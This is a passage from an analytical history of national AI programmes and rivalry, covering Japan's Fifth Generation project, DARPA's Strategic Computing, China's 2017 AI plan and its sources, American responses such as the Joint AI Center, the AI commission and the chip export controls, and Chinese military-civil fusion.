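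Shapiro (1992) agreed that the project had met its technical goals, but said that it had not shown logic programming to be better than other methods. ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's special machines, which few people had. Bibel conceded that ordinary computers had meanwhile improved quickly enough to make up for not being specialized. MITI decided to give the software away, and Shapiro warned that it would fall out of use unless ICOT survived to adapt it to common machines.

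These judges were sympathetic to the project. Bibel wrote that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, and Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had used the evaluation workshop as psychological warfare to make ministry officials extend ICOT's life. Their sympathy is a reason to discount their praise somewhat, but also to believe them when they admit that the project had little commercial effect.

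McCarthy correctly forecast in 1983 that the project would build working parallel machines but would not achieve common sense. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right about Japan's engineering but wrong about its consequences. Bibel noticed that some of those who had talked of a technological war in the early 1980s later called the project a failure because their fears had not come true. He thought they had overreacted both times.

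Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, by Roland and Shiman's count, and it did not produce machine intelligence either. DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant before they were finished. The Navy received two useful planning systems, and the research on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its goals. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that one program for planning military transport was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of DARPA's AI spending in those years.

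Parallel computing was the programme's most visible success, but parallel computers did not sell well outside government. DARPA had backed Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that built some of the most powerful parallel computers of the time. The policy analyst John Alic noted in *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, that 90 per cent of the company's machines went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Alic saw few civilian benefits from the programme as a whole, but thought it misleading to call it a failure because such technologies can take decades to mature.

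Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. If Strategic Computing was a reply to Japan, this could count as a success, but Roland and Shiman share the credit among many programmes and companies, and some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought that Japan would have fallen behind in any case. Treleaven, in London, thought by contrast that the Fifth Generation project had pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously, and that by 1992 they had overtaken the Europeans and narrowed the gap with the Americans.

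The Japanese plan led Western governments to spend more, or at least contributed to the increase, but no spiral followed because MITI did not respond by enlarging the project. It kept to its timetable, welcomed foreign visitors and published its results, and by 1992 the evaluators were asking it to keep the institute open. An arms race in Richardson's sense requires each side to react to the other, and Japan hardly reacted to the West.

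### Copying the organization

Europe borrowed Japan's way of organizing research more than its technology. According to Treleaven, European companies and universities had little contact with each other before 1981, even within one country, and almost none across borders. Ten years later, government-funded research was normally done jointly, at an early stage before the partners began to compete over products. His own university now worked more closely with Philips of the Netherlands, Siemens of Germany and Thomson of France than with any British company. Treleaven advised the Commission on such programmes, so he had some interest in their success, but the change was real and outlasted the fear of Japan that had helped to start it.

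Treleaven most admired how the Japanese had made their plan. They had gathered their own experts, collected the best information from abroad, reached a consensus through debate and distributed the result to industry. In 1992 he still thought the plan was a good map of future research.

Warren thought the same planning had done harm. In his view, MITI had run basic research like industrial development, fixing the length, phases, milestones and even hardware in advance, and this had kept ICOT from changing direction when it needed to. McCarthy had given Americans much the same warning in 1983. They adopted some of this planning anyway because Cooper wanted timelines and milestones to show Congress, though Kahn argued that nobody could predict what research would find. DARPA printed both Kahn's diagram and Cooper's timeline in its October 1983 plan and never reconciled them. Roland and Shiman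 count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing over the following decade, none of which lasted long.

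## How American plans shaped China's 2017 AI plan

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 followed a series of foreign signals, unlike the Western replies to Japan's Fifth Generation project. For nearly three years, Chinese officers and officials had been reading American announcements, including a new military technology strategy and two White House reports on AI. In the same period, a Google program beat two of the world's best players at the board game Go. Some American writers soon argued that Beijing had copied Washington, while others traced the plan to the shock of the Go matches. China also had AI policies that predated both the American announcements and the matches.

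### The third offset

Chuck Hagel, President Obama's defence secretary, announced the military strategy on 15 November 2014 in a speech at the Reagan Library in California. Breaking Defense (2014) reported that he wanted new technologies to keep American forces supreme for another twenty years despite Russian and Chinese challenges. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*, he compared the effort with the first two offsets, so it became known as the third offset.

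The technologies Hagel listed were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing, according to Military Times' *Hagel launches plan to maintain high-tech military* (2014). AI was not among them. It became central to the strategy over the next two years, largely because of Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary whom Hagel had put in charge. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of High-Tech War* (2015), a critical post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, recounts that by December 2015 Work was pursuing the strategy through autonomy, AI, robotics and big data. CNA, a research organization that works mainly for the US Navy, later quoted a definition in which the third offset would "exploit all the advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy".

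The spending that followed is harder to establish. In December 2015, Work said the Pentagon was seeking $12 to 15 billion for these technologies in its 2017 budget, or 2 to 3 per cent of a total request of about $583 billion. That figure was a request, not money spent, and it did not separate AI from robotics and the other technologies. The Pentagon largely dropped the name "Third Offset" after President Trump took office, although RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* credits the strategy with shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

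The second offset depended on electronics that the Soviet Union could not produce. The third relied on AI, but commercial companies led that work, and China had many of them. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, offered a similar reason for doubting that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting advantage.

### AlphaGo

Go began in China more than two thousand years ago and has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Se-dol of South Korea four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player,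 three games to none in Wuzhen, near Shanghai.

Hagel's speech stated an intention that Congress might decline to fund, whereas anyone could watch AlphaGo win. But a company had built AlphaGo for its own reasons, so its victories were weak evidence of what the American government meant to do.

### The White House reports

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, published two reports in October 2016. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), surveyed the field and made 23 recommendations on subjects from air traffic control to autonomous weapons. The second, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set seven priorities for government-funded research. A third report, on automation and jobs, followed in December.

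The reports were mostly about science and public benefit. The U.S. government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted a steady increase, though it named no sum. It argued that companies spend too little on basic research because they pay for all of the work but share the benefits with everyone.

A reader in Beijing could still find signs of rivalry. The council recommended that the government monitor the state of AI in other countries, and the research plan noted that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning. The council named Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy, but not China, as examples of countries with which Washington was discussing AI. Both reports carried a notice that anyone could copy them, and the first invited translation.

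### What China's plan says

The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina published its *Full Translation* (2017), the English version that most American readers used, on 1 August. The translators, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, all specialize in Chinese technology policy. The best-known part of the plan is its three-step schedule.

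| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications, with China as the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

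At the exchange rate of the time, about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the targets for the core industry came to roughly $22 billion, $59 billion and $147 billion. To go from each target to the next, the industry would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025 and by 20 per cent a year after that. The figures are for the industry's size, not budgets, and the plan gives no total for public spending. It calls for the government to use existing funds to attract private money, with the market in the lead.

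The plan has six main tasks. The first three are to build a national system for AI research, an economy that uses AI throughout, and an "intelligent society" with AI in schools, hospitals, courts and policing. The fourth is closer cooperation between civilian and military researchers, usually called military-civil fusion. It includes using AI for command, defence equipment and war-gaming, which the translators call "military deduction". The fifth covers networks and supercomputers, and the sixth covers a new set of large state research projects.

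The State Council's plan also called for the first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and for an initial body of law and the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025. It acknowledged weaknesses, including China's lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It never named the United States and referred only to "developed countries".

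The plan created an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry it out and a committee to advise on strategy. The industry ministry then issued its own three-year plan with concrete measures of progress up to 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). It is less clear how much public spending changed.

### Comparing the texts

In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (Foreign Policy, 2017), Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argued that the Chinese plan was "strikingly similar" to the Obama reports. They listed four shared aims: more long-term research money, cooperation between government and companies, a supply of trained people, and work on the risks. They said many specific details were also similar, and that a reader might suppose the Chinese drafters had the American reports on their desks. The table compares passages on the main subjects side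 by side, which their short opinion article had no room to do.

| Subject | White House reports, 2016 | Chinese plan, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Long-term, high-risk work that industry will not fund | Long-term support for theory that might transform the field |
| People and machines | Research on collaboration between humans and AI | Research on "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines the two |
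| Data | Shared public datasets and test environments | Public data libraries, standard test datasets and cloud platforms |
| Standards | Standards and benchmarks for measuring AI | A national framework of standards and a say in international ones |
| Ethics and safety | Research on both, and ethics teaching for students of AI | A code of conduct for AI designers and checks on possible harm |
| Training | A study of the AI workforce; computer science for all pupils | University degrees in AI, programming in schools and recruitment of leading foreign scientists |
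| Jobs | A further report on automation | Retraining for people in simple, repetitive jobs |
| Government use | Evidence of fairness in decisions about individuals | Courts, policing and "social governance", including early warning of changes in the public mood |
| Weapons | A single policy consistent with the laws of war | AI in command, war-gaming and equipment |
| Industry | No target for size | Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |

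The first seven rows match well, and the row on data is close enough to suggest borrowing. But most of these subjects would occur to any ministry that asked computer scientists what they needed. A mistake or odd phrase shared by both texts would be better evidence of copying, and nobody seems to have found one.

The last three rows show where the plans differ. The Chinese plan has no equivalent of the American recommendations on fairness to individuals, and it treats the military as a customer for AI, whereas the White House mostly discussed legal limits. Its industrial targets belong to a Chinese tradition of planning. Its research priorities also have a Chinese source. They include big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems, a grouping the White House reports do not use. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president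 of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had named almost the same five in a December 2016 article, "Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0".

Allen and Kania stressed the likeness to persuade the Trump administration to take up the policies that Obama had left behind, and the idea that China was already doing so helped their case. Other accounts of the likeness were not all independent of theirs. Kania had helped to translate the plan, and she was quoted in a New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, which called the plan "remarkably similar" to the American reports. Later scholars have often relied on Allen and Kania's Foreign Policy article, which shows that the two governments covered much of the same ground but is weaker evidence that one text came from the other.

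### What 140 Chinese articles show

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* provides better evidence of how Chinese specialists read the American signals. It analyses 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 characters. The sample includes every article in China's largest academic database with both *zhineng* ("intelligent") and *junshi* ("military") in its title. The study combined a review of each article with software that counted words and recorded which ones were adjacent. The articles' writers were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies.

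Even the oldest article, published by Qian Xiaojiang in 1988, described how fast American decision-support software was developing and urged China to act with some urgency. Few people took up the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to rise quickly, soon after Hagel's speech. The growth continued through AlphaGo's victory over Lee, the White House reports and the State Council's plan.

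Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. "USA" was among the twenty most frequent words, excluding "AI", "intelligent" and "military", which occur throughout, and it often appeared in phrases such as "the US proposes" and "the US publishes". Russia was the next most mentioned foreign country or region, followed by Europe, Japan, Britain, Israel, India, France, Germany and Korea. The articles mention the United States more often than all the others combined.

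Many of the writers feared falling behind. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released the third offset to widen its lead over potential opponents. "Being backward means being under the control of others," he warned, and called on China to catch up urgently. Hagel, however, had presented the strategy as a way to preserve a lead that Russia and China were eroding. Each side described its own programme as a response to the other's.

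Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, argued in 2016 that AI was a special case. A country that mechanized its army late could buy the equipment, and one that computerized late could catch up gradually. With AI, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. In his account, the race has an end point, which Richardson's model of arms races lacks, and any delay looks dangerous. Hu and two colleagues also wrote the most cited and most downloaded article in the sample, on how AlphaGo worked and what it might do for military command.

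A few writers disagreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and a lot of imagination could harm military modernization.

The sample comes from a search for two words in titles, which misses many relevant articles. These include articles on "intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*), the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is central, unless the word *junshi* also appears in the title. All the articles are public, so they show what officers and engineers could publish, not what the General Staff advised in private. People who choose to write about military AI usually favour it. The sample also ends in 2022, too early to show how Chinese writers responded to ChatGPT or to American controls on advanced chips.

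It also lacks a comparison with other military subjects. The American armed forces are the strongest in the world and publish a great deal about themselves, so Chinese articles about submarines or army logistics would probably also mention the United States more than any other country. Without comparing such articles, nobody can say whether the American example mattered more for AI. Interest in deep learning was growing everywhere from 2015, which could explain part of the rise, and after July 2017 the plan itself gave Chinese researchers a reason to write about AI. The articles are good evidence that the Chinese defence community watched American programmes anxiously, but weaker evidence about the State Council's plan, which a civilian ministry was responsible for carrying out.

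Writers in China also seem to have overestimated American resolve, a mistake similar to the one Soviet analysts had made over Assault Breaker. Many Chinese writers took the White House reports to mean that Washington was making AI a matter of national strategy. By the time the Chinese plan appeared, a new administration had taken office and had little interest in the reports. According to Allen and Kania, its budget proposed to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent, to $175 million. More than 70 of the 100 posts in the White House science office were empty, and the treasury secretary had said that the effect of AI on jobs was "not even on our radar screen".

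### Chinese reasons for the plan

Chinese ministries issued their first national AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House published its first substantial reports on the subject. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, implemented a 2015 State Council policy on applying the internet across the economy. The White House also announced a working group on AI that May, so the two governments were working on the subject at the same time.

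Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats the belief that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan as a myth. Important parts of the plan came from earlier science plans, and local governments and companies were already making plans of their own. *State Council Releases AI Development Plan*, by USITO, which represents American technology firms in Beijing, links the plan to existing policies on manufacturing, the internet and robotics. CNAS (2019) treats the 2017 plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial policy of May 2015, as the core of China's AI strategy.

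Domestic economic worries also gave the government reasons to act. The plan discusses slower growth, an ageing population and pressure on the environment, and presents AI as a new engine for the economy. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, the vice-minister of science and technology, introduced the plan to the press as a major step in the country's existing strategy of growth through innovation. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through many sectors, not to build artificial general intelligence.

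Chinese companies wanted a plan too. In March 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose a state-backed AI project called China Brain. By 2017, Baidu was leading China's first national deep-learning laboratory and had an AI team of about 1,300 people. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a boom in which every medium-sized technology firm seemed to be showing off a self-driving car. The 2017 plan offered such firms tax relief, public data and help to become "backbone enterprises". These benefits are consistent with successful lobbying, but the public record does not show who persuaded whom.

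Given these Chinese causes, China would probably have produced a national AI plan without the American reports. As with Robert Kahn's request for Strategic Computing in the 1980s, people inside the system already wanted the programme, and foreign plans gave them a good argument for it. The State Council used that argument. The American reports probably influenced the plan's rank and timing, and some of its chapters on data, ethics and training. They had much less influence on its industrial targets and military provisions, the parts that most worried American readers.

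### Was AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment"?

Many accounts of Chinese AI policy compare AlphaGo's victories with the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in October 1957. According to Arthur Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo galvanized Chinese observers, and the government released its plan less than two months later.

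The dates do not support this version. Ke lost his last game on 27 May 2017, six weeks before the State Council completed its plan. A document that assigns work to many ministries and lists dozens of research topics takes much longer than that to prepare. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* obscures this by misdating Ke's defeat to early 2016, alongside Lee's.

Lee's defeat is a better candidate. It came sixteen months before the plan, early enough to affect the drafting. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI said the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The articles by Hu and his colleagues show that it impressed officers too. But Baidu's proposal and the 2015 internet policy came before the match, so it may have sped up and enlarged Chinese efforts but did not start them.

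The comparison with Sputnik also exaggerates what AlphaGo could do. The rocket that launched the satellite could, with some changes, carry a warhead to America, but AlphaGo could only play Go. The National Science and Technology Council noted in 2016 that adapting such a system to other problems would take a great deal of re-engineering. In Go both players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas a commander has to guess where many of the enemy's forces are. Hu nevertheless concluded in the article on AlphaGo that it could revolutionize military decisions.

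Americans drew military lessons from the match as well. A US Army study of the third offset has a chapter on Go and its potential for strategic decision-making. Both armed forces were therefore responding to the same event as well as to each other. Chinese officers found it harder to separate the match from their American rival, because the program belonged to an American company, Google. Hu mentioned it together with Deep Green, a Pentagon project to help commanders foresee how a battle might develop, as though both were parts of one American effort.

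## How Washington read China's plan

American officials could read the State Council's plan in English twelve days after its release. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, also republished the translation in *In Their Own Words*, its series of Chinese documents. During the missile gap debate, American analysts had needed spy planes to learn much less about Soviet plans. Yet American speeches drew mostly on the Chinese plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology, pointed out in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) that these goals take up 530 words of the English text, while the list of tasks takes up 6,704.

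The translators published conflicting interpretations alongside the text. Rogier Creemers wrote for DigiChina that the plan had no single clear objective, such as a moon landing, and looked more like a wish list. He still expected Beijing to spend heavily on it, but he thought foreigners who saw a bid for world domination were missing its main concerns, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and hoped that AI would restore it. Elsa Kania thought China might overtake the United States, and her view was the closest to the one that prevailed in Washington.

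### The 2030 target

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, turned the plan's three dates into a forecast. He said China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025, and that "by 2030, they will dominate the industries", according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). The State Council had hoped only that some Chinese technologies would lead the world by 2025. The next month, CNAS's commentary *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) also gave an earlier date than the plan, reporting that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025.

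Congress heard about the target often. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members, introduced the subject with China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Will Hurd, a Republican congressman helping to prepare a national AI strategy, called China the biggest threat to the United States several times in one talk. *Fortune* (2020) wrote that politicians and Schmidt appeared to be stoking fear of China to win more money for AI, and noted that Schmidt had a large holding in Alphabet and investments in AI start-ups. Robert Cooper had used Japan in much the same way in 1983 while privately doubting the threat, but nobody has shown that Schmidt had similar doubts about China.

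American officials were still citing the 2030 date nine years later. In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) told Congress that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The plan had not named the United States. The paraphrase is logically fair, because two countries cannot both be the world's main centre of AI innovation, but it turns a goal about China's own rank into an aim directed at one rival.

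In the 2025 edition, the agencies had gone further, judging that China almost certainly had a national-level strategy to displace the United States, a phrase they dropped in 2026. The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, still described the 2026 assessment as setting out a coordinated, national-level strategy. Anyone who relied on that summary would have thought China was better organized than the agencies had described.

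The agencies also wrote in 2026, just before the sentence about 2030, that the American lead in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". They recognized that China's effort was partly a response to America's, a point Schmidt and Hurd had not mentioned. In their pages on space, the agencies warned that better American satellites would create a security dilemma for rivals, but they did not use the term for AI.

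Schmidt was wrong that China would be "better than us" by 2025. In mid-2026 The Cipher Brief reported that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to six months, or by about seven months in an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The Americans in the military and Silicon Valley who had scoffed at China's plan when it came out were also wrong.

### The Joint AI Center and the commission

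In June 2018 the Pentagon ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to speed up the use of AI across the armed services. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, described the centre to a House subcommittee that December. Lisa Porter, a senior research official who testified with him, said the United States was "in danger of losing" its lead in AI to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defense Daily reported that the centre would scale up existing commercial and military tools and help to match rival powers' growing investments.

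China's plan helped the Pentagon explain the centre but probably did not inspire it. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary behind the third offset, had started the Pentagon's best-known AI project, Maven, in April 2017, three months before the State Council published the plan. Maven used software to sort through drone video, and the general who ran it became the centre's first director. The Pentagon cited China much as DARPA had cited Japan in 1983.

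Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence law of August 2018, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as his deputy. Its final report, of March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake it within a decade. The commissioners wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025. They also wanted Washington to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They proposed keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips, partly by persuading the Netherlands and Japan to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons but wanted talks with China and Russia about the risk of AI starting a war by accident.

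The government adopted much of what the commission proposed about chips and little of what it proposed about research budgets. In early 2020 the White House had planned to raise non-military AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022, and Congress never approved anything close to the $32 billion the commission proposed. In August 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for American chip-making and research. That law passed partly because of the commission and partly because of a worldwide chip shortage that had stopped production lines at American car factories. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, had joined the White House staff in 2021 to work on technology and national security, which gave the commission's ideas about export controls a direct route into policy.

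### A command or a wish list

Many Americans believed that China could direct its whole society towards the 2030 target. A 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing reported that most analysts saw an advantage in China's unified, whole-of-government effort. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, quoted that sentence to dispute it. Zeng (2020) argued in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that the plan was a loose slogan through which Beijing recognized what provinces and companies were already doing.

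Zeng counts 20 AI plans issued by 14 provinces in 2015 and 2016. Guangdong, the southern manufacturing province, published its plan for intelligent manufacturing in February 2016, a month before AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol. Zeng found that many of the plans provinces issued after July 2017, which looked like obedience, continued the old ones under a new label that might attract central money. The provinces then competed for the same engineers, companies and investors. Eleven of them set 2020 targets for their core AI industries totalling 344 billion yuan, more than twice the State Council's national target of 150 billion. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion.

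Some of the activity was worthless. Zeng cites a Deloitte report which said that 90 or even 99 per cent of China's self-described AI companies were not really AI companies, and that some had used the label to collect subsidies. Total investment in the sector fell by about a third in 2019, and 336 technology start-ups closed. An American who added up the announcements would have overestimated China's effort, much as Congress had exaggerated the Soviet missile force.

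Jeffrey Ding had made a similar argument in 2018, when he described ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments each staking a claim to China's "AI dream". In *China's Uncharacteristic Approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development*, Ding (2023) found that in other industries China usually aims for self-sufficiency, backs a few chosen companies and relies on military demand, whereas in AI it had used more open-source software, more firms and the commercial market. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

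In Sheehan's "wish list" account, Beijing published hundreds of things it wanted, from smart fisheries to brain-inspired chips, and left local officials to supply them. The Communist Party promotes officials partly on their results, so ambitious mayors had good reason to choose a few items and fund them. One development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan, about $1.3 billion, into an AI fund. Cheng (2025) found that local governments still bring AI firms into line with Beijing's aims mainly through financial support and seldom through coercion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government's newer "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy works the same way, with local governments and investors responding to signals from the centre.

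This account can be overstated. Some of Zeng's provincial "AI plans" were about robots or networked sensors, and the earliest dates from 2009, so the count exaggerates how far the provinces were ahead of Beijing. The inflated targets also show that local officials took Beijing's signal seriously. After four trips to China in 2018, Gregory Allen estimated in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that total Chinese government spending on AI was in the tens of billions of dollars. Sheehan himself made an exception for AI chips and military projects, which Beijing directed much more closely and which mattered most to the Pentagon.

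The loose system also changed direction more than once instead of moving steadily toward the 2030 goal. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide the years since 2017 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders encourage AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | What the government did |
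|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, and catching up | Invested heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Punished technology companies and regulated algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Loosened rules to help companies |
| From early 2025 | Strong in AI, but with a weak economy | Promoted wide use of AI, with its next step uncertain |

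Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Much of this money was private. The government also redirected venture funds that it had been setting up since 2005, and these reached inland provinces that private investors avoided.

In the second, regulators stopped the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group and fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the Chinese internet, overtook the science ministry as the main authority on AI. It required companies to register their recommendation algorithms and to promote "positive energy". These measures weakened some of the companies that American officials saw as Beijing's instruments. Singer and Sheehan attribute them partly to confidence, since Chinese firms then dominated the world market for facial recognition and many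 in the party thought China had caught up. American commissioners were warning about falling behind China in the same months that Chinese officials felt secure enough to punish their own industry.

ChatGPT ended that confidence in November 2022. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for similar programs that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much milder. The economy had grown only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and by mid-2023 youth unemployment was above 20 per cent.

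Singer and Sheehan fit the four periods to two causes, confidence and growth, after the fact, and almost any pair of causes can be made to fit four cases. But the reversals are well documented. Americans were right that China's leaders wanted to lead the world in AI, but wrong to assume that the leaders knew how to get there and that everyone below them was following instructions.

### Military-civil fusion

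American officials worried most about the part of the plan on military-civil fusion. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, told an audience in San Francisco that Chinese companies and researchers had to share their technology with the military "under penalty of law". If he was right, selling advanced technology to any Chinese company risked passing it to the military.

A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and foreigners have good reason to fear it, but Pompeo's claim was broader. Kot's (2025) thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, traces military-civil fusion back to Hu Jintao, who proposed it as China's leader in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016 and set up a central commission to run it in January 2017. The Gulf War was part of the reason for the policy. Chinese researchers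 cited figures showing that the equipment used in it had drawn on more than 1,000 categories of industrial technology, against about 160 in the Second World War, and concluded that no defence industry could supply all of them by itself.

The measures Kot describes mostly gave private firms access to defence work. In 2005 the State Council formally allowed them to compete for defence contracts, and in 2015 the military started a website to advertise the contracts. By an official count, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian firms were taking part in military development and production in 2016. In 2021 Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials were treating an unfinished policy as if it were complete.

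The strongest evidence for the American worry comes from the Chinese military's purchases. Researchers at CSET examined 343 AI contracts that the military published in 2020 and identified 273 suppliers. About 61 per cent were private technology companies. Two-thirds of these companies had opened since 2010, and most were small.

These firms presumably bid because they wanted the business, so the contracts do not support Pompeo's account of compulsion. But for an American official deciding whether to approve a sale, willing suppliers are at least as hard to deal with as compelled ones. A blacklist of known military suppliers will miss a company that opened last year. Chinese civilian firms also have better access to foreign technology than state arms makers do, so the military can obtain through them what it could not import itself.

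The Pentagon was trying to do something similar at home, since Deasy's new centre depended on commercial AI. In 2018 Google's employees objected to its work on Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. American officials therefore knew that an American firm could refuse military work. They had no comparable case from China, and it is reasonable to doubt that a large Chinese company could refuse as openly. Washington was right to fear that technology would leak to the Chinese military, but its account of how Chinese companies work was exaggerated.

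### The chip controls

Kot argues that this difficulty in telling civilian from military users shaped American export policy, and calls the ease of telling them apart "distinguishability". Distinguishability is lower when private firms are more subordinate to the state and when civilian and military industries are more closely connected. Jervis had written about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, while Kot argues that a foreign government judges the country as well as the technology.

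The history of American trade with China fits the argument fairly well. In the 1990s Washington believed it could tell civilian buyers from military ones, and its export rules depended on this. From 1996 an American company could sell a computer rated up to 7,000 on the official scale to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000. Even in 2020, $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled technologies, and almost 98 per cent of them went without a licence.

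The Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that Americans may not freely supply, shows how the policy changed. The department added Huawei, the telecommunications company, in May 2019. From then to March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations on the list grew almost sixfold. The number listed for helping the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The department mentioned military-civil fusion in its published reasons for listing 175 of them.

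On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department went beyond restricting sales to listed buyers and required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to anyone in China. The rule covered ordinary commercial chips with no military modifications. The department said these chips helped China design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. When it tightened the rule a year later, it explicitly cited military-civil fusion.

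Kot's evidence has two weaknesses. A published rule gives only the reasons the government chose to state, and officials had others. The department justified the Huawei listing mainly by the company's dealings with Iran, and the Trump administration also used the listing as leverage in trade talks. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A government with that aim would restrict chips even if it could identify every military buyer.

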